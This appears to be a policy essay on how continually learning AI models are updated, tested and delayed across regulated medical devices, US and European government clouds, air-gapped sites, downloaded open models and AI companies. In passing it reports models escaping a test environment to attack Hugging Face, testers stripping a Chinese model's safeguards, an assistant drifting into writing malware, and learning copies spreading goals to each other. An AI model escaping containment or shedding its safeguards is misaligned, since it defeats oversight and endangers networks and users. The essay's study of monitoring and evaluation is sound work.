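A single check before the first release isn't enough for an AI system that keeps learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant that refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. It then spends six months learning from users, including security researchers who legitimately discuss attacks. Many users who argue with its refusals also have good reasons, so it gradually learns to give in. The evaluators' report no longer describes how the assistant behaves, even though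 nobody has attacked it.

Developers who update a system frequently can still check each release. Cursor runs every new version of Composer through automatic tests within its five-hour cycle. Slower checks, such as several weeks of work by outside experts, take too long to repeat for every version. A regulator could require the quick tests every night and the slow ones every quarter.

Quarterly inspections alone would leave long gaps. A model that updates nightly goes through about 90 versions between inspections, and a harmful behavior that appears on a random night would last about 45 days on average before the next inspection. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the tested version before it must be evaluated again, and keeping detailed logs of what the model has learned. It also hopes researchers will learn to check whether the internal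 mechanisms behind a model's refusals have survived each update, but the tools for that don't exist yet.

Inspection is also much easier if there is only one model. Wilf-Townsend expects that if models learn from individual users, there could be at least as many models as users. Suppose a provider runs a thousand private copies, ten of which have become dangerous. An inspector who tested 50 at random would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten, and would need to test about 260 for a 95% chance. Monitoring every copy would avoid this problem, but he warns that it could expose each customer's private work. It may also be unclear who should answer for a bad update. In one of his examples, an insurance agent's ordinary use of a tool gradually teaches it to discriminate, although neither the agent nor the developer intended this.

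*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, proposes testing how a system changes as well as what it can do at release. Before deployment, evaluators would put copies of the system through long simulated histories of work, with ordinary users, hostile users, and tasks the system chose. At intervals they would pause each copy's learning and measure its abilities and tendencies. They could then use the records to train a monitor that predicts how a deployed copy will change, so that someone can intervene beforehand.

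Such a monitor could fail in two ways. Tiny differences in early experience might lead to very different behaviour later, as in weather forecasting. Or every simulated history might settle into harmless behaviour while some rare sequence of tasks leads to much worse behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't know how common either problem would be. They recommend testing today's systems to find out, and building agents that stop learning or return to an earlier state when predictions become unreliable.

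Some regulators have moved towards repeated checks. The EU's voluntary code of practice calls for developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to update the safety reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) describes a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices that the FDA published in August 2026. The agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards, including periodic tests, much as doctors are reassessed after they qualify. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* adds that the FDA is also asking about devices that keep learning in use. Lenz cautions that the FDA has been reluctant to make this trade in the past, despite guidance that allows it, and that some of the monitoring may need new legal powers.

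### Learning in planned batches

China's medical device rules come closest to stopping AI systems from learning while in use. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (Liu and Yu, 2026) reports that a device there may not keep learning after it enters service and that its algorithm must stay locked. The manufacturer may still train a new version elsewhere and submit it for approval. European device law has a similar effect in practice, while the FDA allows automatic updates in principle.

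Changes are easier to test in batches. In the Fibresolve comparison, each patient with the disease accounted for 1.2 percentage points of the detection rate, so the test couldn't have measured a nightly gain of a tenth of a point. A year of such gains, tested together, would be large enough to detect. Under nightly approval, if each version only had to be nearly as good as the one before, a device could also lose a tenth of a point each night and be ten points worse after a hundred nights. Comparing each version with the one the FDA originally authorised prevents this.

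Testing requirements also favour one shared version over many private ones. The FDA recommends test data from several sites, generally different from those that supplied the training data. A manufacturer can run such a test once for an update that goes to 500 hospitals. If each hospital's copy learned separately, the manufacturer might need 500 evaluations, and data from other sites would be a poor test of whether a copy had learned its own hospital's habits. Device rules may therefore encourage manufacturers to pool learning across hospitals, while privacy law discourages hospitals from taking part.

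Batching lessons can also make improvements arrive more suddenly. If a manufacturer tests a year's lessons together and sends the approved version to all 500 hospitals, every hospital could have it within thirty days, though some of the lessons would be a year old. The advertising firm would have started using each of its own agent's lessons the morning after the agent learned it.

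## Government clouds and sites cut off from central updates

Some of the most sensitive work takes place where a provider can't simply switch its customers to a new model. A government agency may need security approval before its staff can use an AI service. If its network has no outside connection, someone also has to bring in each later version. US agencies now get new models much faster than they did in 2023, even on some classified networks, but a disconnected site still can't contribute to a shared pool.

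### Security approval for American agencies

US federal agencies generally have to choose cloud services that have passed FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program. Agencies share its security assessments, so each one doesn't have to examine every service from scratch. FedRAMP traditionally had low, moderate and high levels, depending on how much harm a breach would do. Each agency still decides whether its staff may use an approved service.

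The Defense Department uses its own scale of Impact Levels. According to the consultancy AIS, Level 4 covers controlled but unclassified information, such as sensitive logistics details, and Level 5 covers more sensitive data linked directly to military operations. Level 6 covers Secret information. Top Secret systems follow a separate directive issued by the intelligence community. Microsoft (2025) says its service for running OpenAI's models had approval for every US government classification level by April 2025.

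An approval often covers the cloud service rather than each model on it. According to Anthropic's *Model availability in Claude for Government*, new models normally reach agencies within two days of their commercial release, without a separate FedRAMP audit or any action by the agency. An agency that wants advance notice or a chance to refuse has to arrange it with Anthropic. Amazon, however, authorises each Claude model individually in AWS GovCloud, its separate data centres for government work, according to Anthropic's *Claude for government*.

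A model that learned from an agency's work might need more scrutiny than an ordinary new model. OpenAI adds features to its approved service by notifying FedRAMP of significant changes (OpenAI, 2026), and lasting updates to a model from officials' conversations could well count as such a change.

### How long agencies wait for new models

The table shows how many days passed between a model's public release and its announced arrival in a government service.

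| Model | Public release | Government service | Available there | Lag (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| GPT-4 | Mar 14, 2023 | Azure Government | Jun 7, 2023 | 85 |
| GPT-4 | Mar 14, 2023 | Isolated intelligence network | May 7, 2024 | 420 |
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | Azure Government | Aug 12, 2024 | 91 |
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | Azure Top Secret | Jan 2025 | about 250 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 29, 2025 | AWS GovCloud | Nov 10, 2025 | 42 |
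| GPT-5.2 | Dec 11, 2025 | Azure Secret and Top Secret | Jan 15, 2026 | 35 |
| GPT-5.6 | Jul 9, 2026 | ChatGPT Enterprise, FedRAMP Moderate | Jul 10, 2026 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Sep 1, 2026 | AWS GovCloud | Sep 1, 2026 | 0 |

On unclassified systems, the lag between commercial and government release fell from about three months to almost nothing. SiliconANGLE's *Azure Government cloud gets access to OpenAI’s generative AI models* (2023) reported that GPT-4 had arrived in Azure Government, and Microsoft (2024) announced the same for GPT-4o. Amazon's lag was still 33 days for Claude Opus 4.8 in June 2026, according to AI Radar, a site that summarises Amazon's announcements. Two months later, AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's new frontier model is now available* (2026) announced the model for GovCloud on the day of its commercial release.

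Officials may not get a model until weeks after it becomes available to government. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026) reported that federal customers could get GPT-5.6 one day after the public, but staff at the Department of Health and Human Services received it in late July, two or three weeks later. Amazon authorises each model separately, so an agency may also have to wait for authorisation after a model appears in GovCloud.

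Other government services lag much further behind. Microsoft's documentation shows that in early 2026, Copilot Studio, the company's tool for building agents, offered GPT-4o for written prompts in two government clouds but not in the Defense Department's. Microsoft planned to retire GPT-4o from Azure Government on October 1, 2026, and its retirement schedule recommended GPT-4.1 as the replacement. An agency that switched on that day would move to a model that was already 535 days old. It could then keep using GPT-4.1 until October 2027, nine months after OpenAI shuts the model down on its own service.

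### What shortened the wait

FedRAMP used to be a serious bottleneck. In the ten years to mid-2024, it authorised fewer than 350 services, and more than 75 were still waiting for review (FedRAMP, 2025). In March 2025 it announced a faster process called 20x, which relies more on automated evidence and less on written descriptions of security. That August, the General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, gave priority to AI chat services that could meet the requirements within two months (GSA, 2025). FedRAMP cleared its backlog in fiscal 2025 and issued 144 authorisations, up from an average of fewer than 50 a year.

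The priority scheme favoured products that keep customers' data separate. FedRAMP put ChatGPT Enterprise first on its list and noted that the product "guarantees data separation and protection". A provider that pooled what its agents learned at different agencies would therefore give up a feature that had helped it get approval quickly.

The 20x process probably explains GPT-5.6's one-day lag. OpenAI's service had received moderate-level approval through 20x in April 2026, and GPT-5.6 joined the service under that approval. But 20x can't explain Fable 5.1's same-day arrival in GovCloud, which operates at the high level. Will reported in November that no service had yet earned a high-level certificate through 20x (*FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, 2026). The first certificate of any kind under the finished process came more than 17 months after 20x was announced.

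Recent procurement deals have lowered prices more than they have shortened the wait for updates. In 2025 Anthropic offered agencies Claude for $1 and promised continuous updates. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its licence fee for governments, normally $15 a month per user, and halved the price of usage, according to its *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*. State, local and tribal governments can get the same offer. Cheaper access may lead many more officials to use current models, but the default seat in Anthropic's federal offer doesn't include its Opus models.

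Security approval can't settle a political dispute. FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026) noted that the company was still in a legal battle with the Defense Department that began over Anthropic's usage restrictions.

### European sovereign clouds

European governments also worry that a foreign government might order an American provider to hand over data or stop a service. A sovereign cloud is meant to prevent this by giving local companies or staff control of the machines. In France, the defence company Thales controls S3NS, which runs Google's cloud technology, while Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which runs Microsoft's. In Germany, SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud runs Microsoft's technology for public bodies. Amazon operates its own European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Brandenburg in January 2026 with European management and far fewer AI models than its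 ordinary data centres.

In September 2025 SAP and OpenAI announced a service for German officials on Delos Cloud, with a launch planned for 2026. GPT-5 was released on August 7, so even a January 1 launch would have given those officials their first OpenAI model on that cloud 147 days after GPT-5's release. The French developer Mistral can deliver more directly, because it already lets customers run its models on their own machines. There seems to be no public record of release dates across these clouds from which to build a table like the American one.

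Some of the delay comes from independent checking. S3NS, for example, inspects Google's software updates before installing them. If it checked a new learning algorithm the same way, its customers would get the algorithm late, but all at the same time.

European organisations that only need their data to stay in the EU can avoid most of this wait. Amazon offered Claude Opus 4.8 through its ordinary European data centres, which keep data in the region but remain under Amazon's control. Privacy and competition law have also delayed consumer products in Europe.

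### Carrying a model across an air gap

An air-gapped deployment runs on machines with no network connection to the model's provider. Installing or upgrading a model there usually takes several steps.

1. The provider packages the weights with the software that runs them and adds a digital signature.
2. Someone carries the package in on an encrypted drive or sends it through a one-way link.
3. Staff inside check the signature, scan the files for malicious code and test the model on spare machines.
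4. They switch users to the new version and keep the old one in case something goes wrong.

A one-way link, or data diode, typically has a light transmitter on the outside and only a receiver on the inside, so no software fault can make it send anything back. When a site uses drives instead, staff may keep or destroy any drive that has been connected to the secure network. Unless someone approves their release, prompts, error reports and even counts of failed tool calls stay inside, and the provider can't use them to improve its model.

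Moving the files takes little time. Qwen3.5, the open model that Thomson Reuters retrained, has 397 billion weights, which fill 397 gigabytes at one byte each. A one-way link that carries a gigabit per second would deliver them in 53 minutes. A 160-megabyte adapter would take just over a second. Most of the delay comes from security checks and testing, which an agency could speed up.

Manson (2024) reported in May that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies on a network fully cut off from the internet and accessible only to the US government. A Microsoft executive said no major language model had run this way before. The model could read files but didn't learn from them. The executive explained that an agency wouldn't want a model to learn from its questions and somehow reveal the information later. That concern would apply even if the model never left the network.

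By January 2026 Microsoft was offering GPT-5.2 in its air-gapped Secret and Top Secret clouds, 35 days after the public release. The lag had fallen by more than 90% in under two years, even though the clouds were still disconnected from the internet. Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure* (2026) attributes the faster schedule to customers who wanted advanced models sooner.

Google made its Gemini models generally available in air-gapped form in August 2025 (SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025)), almost 21 months after the first Gemini model came out. Customers can run them on Google's equipment in their own data centres. Google's air-gapped system had received Level 6 approval in May 2025 and already had approval for Top Secret work (Palmer, 2025). Since April 2026, the cloud company Cirrascale has also offered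 air-gapped Gemini from its data centres (TechIntelPro's *Cirrascale Brings Gemini On-Premises via Google Distributed Cloud* (2026)).

An air-gapped cloud can still have a central operator. Microsoft can upgrade the service for many agencies inside its Top Secret cloud, much as it does for companies outside. Portable systems are harder to update centrally. Google sells a rugged appliance for disaster zones and remote research stations that works without a connection to Google or the internet, according to TechRadar's *Google Cloud unveils its most rugged and tough deployment to date*. Someone might have to visit each appliance to install a new model.

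### What classified agents could share

Secrecy rules would restrict pooling even among agencies on the same network. In the 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote a formal version of these rules for the US Air Force. Let L(x) be the classification of x, and C(x) the set of compartments, or restricted programmes, that it draws on. Information may flow from x to y only if

L(x) ≤ L(y) and C(x) ⊆ C(y)

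An agent could bring skills learned from unclassified work into a Secret network, but it couldn't take skills learned from Secret work out. If an agency treats an adapter as containing all its training data, one Top Secret document among 10,000 unclassified ones makes the whole adapter Top Secret.

When data is compartmented, a model that pools lessons from more programmes has fewer permitted users. If ten programmes each independently cleared half of an agency's staff, only about one person in a thousand would be cleared for all ten and able to use an adapter trained on them. Agencies could avoid this by sharing short written lessons that a security officer has reviewed, such as a better way to organise a search.

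An air gap blocks contributions far more effectively than it blocks improvements. An intelligence agency could receive an updated pooled model every month without contributing to it. The provider would not get the agency's experience, which might be valuable for intelligence work but would probably add little to an agent's general office skills.

### Companies that run downloaded models

A company can cut itself off from a provider's updates without any special security arrangements by downloading an open-weight model and running it on machines it controls. The developer then can't upgrade that copy, withdraw it or see what it learns.

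In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report by their Republican chairs on American firms that use Chinese models this way. Their seven-month investigation used Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker, Anysphere, as its main examples. The models were cheap, easy to customise and close to the best American systems in performance.

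IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes how Airbnb and DoorDash used Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, though it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately.

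Alibaba couldn't send a better learning algorithm to Airbnb's copies of its model, but Airbnb could install a published method itself without waiting for anyone's release schedule. Airbnb also has plenty of experience to learn from, since its assistant, at 80,000 exchanges a day, would reach a thousand tasks in 18 minutes. A company with its own machine-learning team might start using a new method within days, while one that had hired a contractor to set up its model might do nothing for a year. A private fine-tune could also make a company slower to change its base model.

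Cursor shows that a downloaded model can become part of a centrally updated fleet. It built Composer 2 on a downloaded base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a fact that became public only after an independent developer identified the model. Moonshot can't update Composer, but Cursor updates it through a five-hour training loop. Cursor's customers are therefore much closer to the fleet that Patel imagines than to an isolated site.

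Developers may also stop offering new versions on the same terms. According to the House committee, some big commercial users must now agree their own terms with the developer under newer Chinese licences. The committee also cites reports that the Chinese government has considered keeping the country's best models from foreign users. Companies can keep running what they have already downloaded, so a change like this could leave many of them on the last version they could freely use.

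The chairs' proposal might make upgrades less staggered. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that they want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. If Congress set one deadline, the affected companies would have to replace their models at about the same time. Some might download another model, but others would probably move to an American provider that updates its models centrally.

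### How much AI use these settings cover

No good figure exists for the share of AI use in government clouds, at disconnected sites or on companies' own copies. Will quotes FedRAMP acknowledging that it lacks the data to show how widely agencies use the services approved in its pilot. Intelligence agencies have good reason not to publish their usage data.

Government staff are probably a small share of AI users. The US federal government has roughly two million civilian employees and 1.3 million active-duty troops. Even if all of them used an AI service with 500 million users, they would make up less than 1% of the total. This comparison may understate their share of AI use, because a few thousand analysts running agents day and night could do far more work than the same number of typical users.

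Downloaded models could account for much more. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites the committees' figure that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading open-model repository over a year. But downloads are a poor measure of use, because one engineer may delete a model after an afternoon, while Airbnb can download one once and use it millions of times. Spending isn't a good measure either, because Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing.

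The House committee calls Chinese open-weight models widely used across the American economy, while Kulp found in mid-2026 that few businesses used open-weight models extensively. Both may be right if many companies use them for only one or two narrow jobs.

Suppose companies' own copies do 25% of all AI work, government clouds do 2% and air-gapped sites do 0.5%. If none of them upgraded within thirty days but everyone else did, S(30) would be 0.725, well above one half. These settings would need to account for more than half of all work to prevent a "simultaneous" improvement by themselves, or more than a tenth under the stricter 90% threshold. If the fleet includes only the copies that a provider runs, companies' own copies don't count.

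### Whether arriving late is safer

Waiting gives other users time to discover a new model's faults. The GPT-4o update that flattered users lasted only a few days, so an agency that adopted new versions 35 days late would have missed it. In a more serious case, Nextgov/FCW reported that a group of OpenAI models including GPT-5.6 Sol had escaped a testing environment and attacked the networks of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, was publicly warning developers about such lapses by July 23, two weeks after GPT-5.6's public release. An agency that waited 35 days could have considered the incident before adopting the model.

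But attackers don't wait for an agency's approval process. In September 2026, according to the House committee, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. Its ability was comparable to that of Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Bot Mutiny reports that the Zhipu model's safeguards originally refused about 95% of harmful requests, but testers reduced the refusal rate to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400.

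If attackers can get the best models' abilities after about five months, a defender who gets new models after 35 days is still almost four months ahead. One who waits 420 days, as intelligence agencies did for GPT-4, would be almost nine months behind. The five-month figure comes from one model and one kind of skill, and an air gap makes a site harder to attack. Still, the comparison suggests that a short delay can reduce risk, while a delay of a year or more probably increases it.

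An agency can also handle the two kinds of update separately, installing security fixes for the surrounding software within days while testing new weights for a month. Companies that run downloaded models have to do this work themselves. With nobody to warn them about a hidden weakness, they could use a flawed model for years without noticing. The committees cited researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics.

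Isolation also makes a bad version harder to remove. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers in one evening, but it couldn't have done that to a copy on a submarine. If an isolated agent picked up a dangerous habit over six months of learning, the provider wouldn't see it. The people at the site would have to find the problem and restore an earlier copy themselves.

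## The users and settings these brakes do not reach

Disconnected sites, regulated devices and cautious banks delay improvement in the average copy in a provider's fleet. The test for "simultaneous" improvement reflects that average because it measures when improved copies do half of the fleet's work. Someone worried about a dangerous new ability would instead want to know when the first few thousand copies have it. If agents somewhere learn to break into company networks, a bank is in danger that same week, even if its own agents run last year's model.

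One objection to the whole institutional argument is that contracts, privacy law and slow approvals bind the slowest customers, while a sudden change in capability or risk may depend on the fastest. Three groups work largely outside these limits: people who use consumer apps, the AI companies' own staff, and small firms or individual developers who accept data sharing for a lower price or a better product.

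### Consumer apps

OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million subscribers in November 2026, according to *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI chooses the default model for these users, and its consumer terms let it train on their chats unless they opt out.

Almost all of OpenAI's users are consumers, but businesses brought in about half of its $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026. TNW's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT* reports that consumers brought in 60% of revenue at the start of the year and that businesses had passed them by August, months ahead of the company's forecast. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). PitchBook (2026) put businesses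 at 80% of Anthropic's revenue in June.

Suppose every consumer gets an improvement within thirty days and no business does. Measured by revenue, S(30) would be 0.5 at OpenAI, which is the threshold, and 0.2 at Anthropic. For the two together it would be about 0.31, though the companies calculate revenue differently. These estimates are low, since many businesses would also upgrade within thirty days.

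Most of what people do in consumer apps isn't work. Work accounted for 47% of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2024 and 27% a year later. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) describes a steady decline in work's share through December 2025, based on 100,000 conversations. But between June 2024 and June 2025, the number of work messages more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day, because total messages grew from 451 million to 2.6 billion a day.

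Some work has also moved to other products. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) says its consumer figures understate workplace use because they exclude business and education plans and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Anthropic (2026) found that coding moved from the Claude app to the API between November 2025 and February 2026. Over that period, personal use of the app rose from 35% to 42% of conversations and coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because some students were on holiday. That leaves work at roughly 46% in both months.

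This migration helps the institutional argument, because providers don't train on API traffic by default. The amounts are large. Earlier in 2026, when ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, OpenAI said its APIs were processing over 15 billion tokens a minute, or about 22 trillion a day. Even if people were sending five billion chat messages a day by then, and each exchange used 1,000 tokens, the API would have handled more than four times as much text. (An agent often rereads the same files at every step, so this comparison exaggerates how much more there is to learn from API traffic.)

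### Inside the AI companies

An AI company can train on its own staff's work without any customer's permission, and its staff can use a model long before anyone else. According to Patel, Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos from February 2026, and the public got access in June. ByteDance measured learning speed doubling every three months. If that rate held over those four months, the staff had agents that learned about 2.5 times as fast as the public's.

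The staff are few, but each can run many agents. Suppose 4,000 employees each supervise 25 agents, and each agent finishes ten tasks a day. The company would then collect a million tasks a day, as many as the hypothetical pool of a thousand firms held in total. Nearly all of them would concern software, experiments and running an AI company.

That is also the work these companies most want to automate. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's prospectus as making "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, its core business plan. On his reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this.

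Companies may never release the most powerful learning agents to the public. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* distinguishes bounded updates, which keep an agent close to the version that evaluators tested, from unbounded ones, which let it drift any distance. It also separates updates that people can read, such as written notes, from opaque ones, such as most changes to weights. Agents with unbounded, opaque updates are the riskiest, and the post describes their release to the general public as somewhat unlikely. Companies might instead limit such an agent to difficult research by their staff and a few trusted partners, and release snapshots of it as often as they can test them thoroughly. Each snapshot would directly replace the previous one.

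This arrangement would respect every customer's ban on training but could still produce a sudden improvement. A single release would bring customers months of learning from inside the company, a bigger step than a daily update, and everyone on the default setting would get it at once. Only the controls on versions would slow it down.

The forecast depends on what competitors and regulators do. The post predicts that open-source developers will release unbounded learners once continual learning is widespread. If those learners were much more capable, the big companies might feel they had to follow. Regulators might also press companies to keep the gap between internal and public models small. The post leaves open whether the main risk will come from internal or external use.

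Patel expects competition to shrink the gap, since a model kept inside the company learns nothing from customers. The two forecasts differ mainly over where the useful experience is. A company loses little by waiting if its own research teaches its models nearly everything they need, but it falls further behind each month if they have to learn from work in places such as hospitals and factories.

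### Small firms and individual developers

OpenAI's models reached more than two million businesses by the summer of 2026, according to CTV News. Business revenue that autumn ran at about $25 billion a year, or roughly $12,500 per business. The typical customer must spend far less, since large companies pull the average up. 杨 reports that OpenAI's products for small and medium-sized firms grew more in the third quarter than in the previous six quarters combined.

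A firm of five people rarely has a committee that approves new models, so it can upgrade as soon as it likes. But standard business plans exclude its data from training by default, just as they do for banks. Its work can become training data when its staff use personal accounts, when it relies on a free service, or when it leaves data sharing on, as about half of Cursor's users did in 2025.

Small firms do some of the same kinds of work as large firms that keep their data private. A two-lawyer practice owes its clients the same confidentiality as a large firm, and a village doctor's records fall under the same health law as a hospital's, so the law limits what they can share even if nobody in the office has read the AI provider's terms. A six-person machine shop is freer to share. If its agent learns how fast to cut a difficult alloy and the shop shares its data, the lesson could help a large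 manufacturer that has refused to share anything.

### Whether chats and code teach other jobs

These groups can improve agents everywhere only if skills carry over from one kind of work to another. The evidence from the cases already described is mixed. Cursor and SpaceX intended Grok 4.5 for finance and law as well as programming, but Thomson's legal training made its model worse at coding, and Amazon's forecasts for one product generally did not improve with data on other products.

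Some habits probably carry over from one kind of work to another. An agent that learns from failed software tests to check its results before handing them over should also be a better legal assistant. But it can't learn from programming which clauses a particular judge refuses to enforce.

Consumer chats touch on medicine and law, because people ask about rashes and tenancy agreements. OpenAI classes a message as "asking" when someone wants information and as "doing" when they want the model to produce something or carry out a task. Questions about a rash would mostly count as asking, and a model can learn little from them because the person seldom reports back what the dermatologist found.

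A large volume of consumer messages could make up for weak transfer. The table starts with a hospital whose agents have done 1,000 tasks, on the learning curve assumed earlier, and adds one day of ChatGPT's consumer work messages at the June 2025 level of 716 million. It shows the hospital's relative error for different assumptions about how much the agents learn from one message. In the last column, half of the error comes from gaps that only hospital work can fill.

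| Value of one message, in hospital tasks | Error if chats can fill every gap | Error if chats can fill half the gaps |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 0.251 | 0.251 |
| One millionth | 0.225 | 0.238 |
| One ten-thousandth | 0.107 | 0.179 |
| One hundredth | 0.043 | 0.147 |

If chats could teach everything, messages that each taught only a ten-thousandth as much as a hospital task would more than halve the hospital's error in a day. In the last column, the error can't fall below 0.126 however many messages the provider collects. The example favors chats, because it assumes that every message is available for training and teaches something new. There seems to be no measurement of how much a hospital's agent learns from a chat, so we don't know which row is right.

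### Whether AI research could be enough by itself

AI research could raise ability in every field without any transfer of this kind, because it produces better models and learning algorithms. A hospital could use these without having contributed anything, though its agents would still need experience of that hospital's work.

There may also be a limit to how far research agents can go. The same forum post quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who believes that language models can't do "open-ended continual learning", meaning inventing new fields and then building further fields on those, with no human input. If they can, he expects it to require constant changes to the weights, because he can't see centuries of new knowledge working from a context window alone. If he is right about the weights, agents that only keep notes would stop improving at some point, so AI companies have a strong reason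 to run the riskier kind of learner, which updates its weights, in-house.

An agent can learn some dangerous skills with almost no transfer from other kinds of work. Software work directly teaches it to find flaws in code, and work inside an AI company teaches it to train models. Programmers who share their sessions and AI companies' staff are among the least restricted users. The objection is therefore much stronger for cyberattacks and automated AI research than for surgery, where the controls restrict access to the useful experience.

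### How much protection the slow customers still provide

A defender of the institutional argument can reply that an AI that learns in fewer settings gains less experience, reaches fewer sensitive systems and gives people more time to notice its faults.

The loss of experience matters mostly in fields where organizations hold out together, so the limits on agents' access are a better reason for comfort. An agent that picks up a bad habit in a chat app can mislead people, but it can't move a bank's money or change a patient's insulin dose. If the bank and the hospital adopt new versions four months late, the habit reaches their systems four months late, or never if someone fixes it first. These controls don't stop an attacker's agent from breaking into the bank from outside, and they don't cover the AI companies' own agents, which may be working on the code that trains and monitors the next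 model.

Delaying an upgrade helps a hospital if earlier users notice the fault first. Among 716 million work messages a day, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 would appear about 7,000 times daily, and somebody would probably complain long before the hospital upgraded. But a mistake that affects only children's doses might never appear in a chat or a coding session, so the hospital could wait a year and still be the first to find it.

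Faults that develop through learning are harder to catch early. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that before release, evaluators would struggle to build a memory like the one an agent forms over months of real work, in which later entries depend on earlier ones. Copies that share a memory bank or weight updates could also pass goals to each other, which the post calls memetic spread. This could happen inside an AI company before any outsider had used the model. Staff can look for such problems during four months of internal use, but fewer people are looking, and their employer has a commercial reason to release the model.
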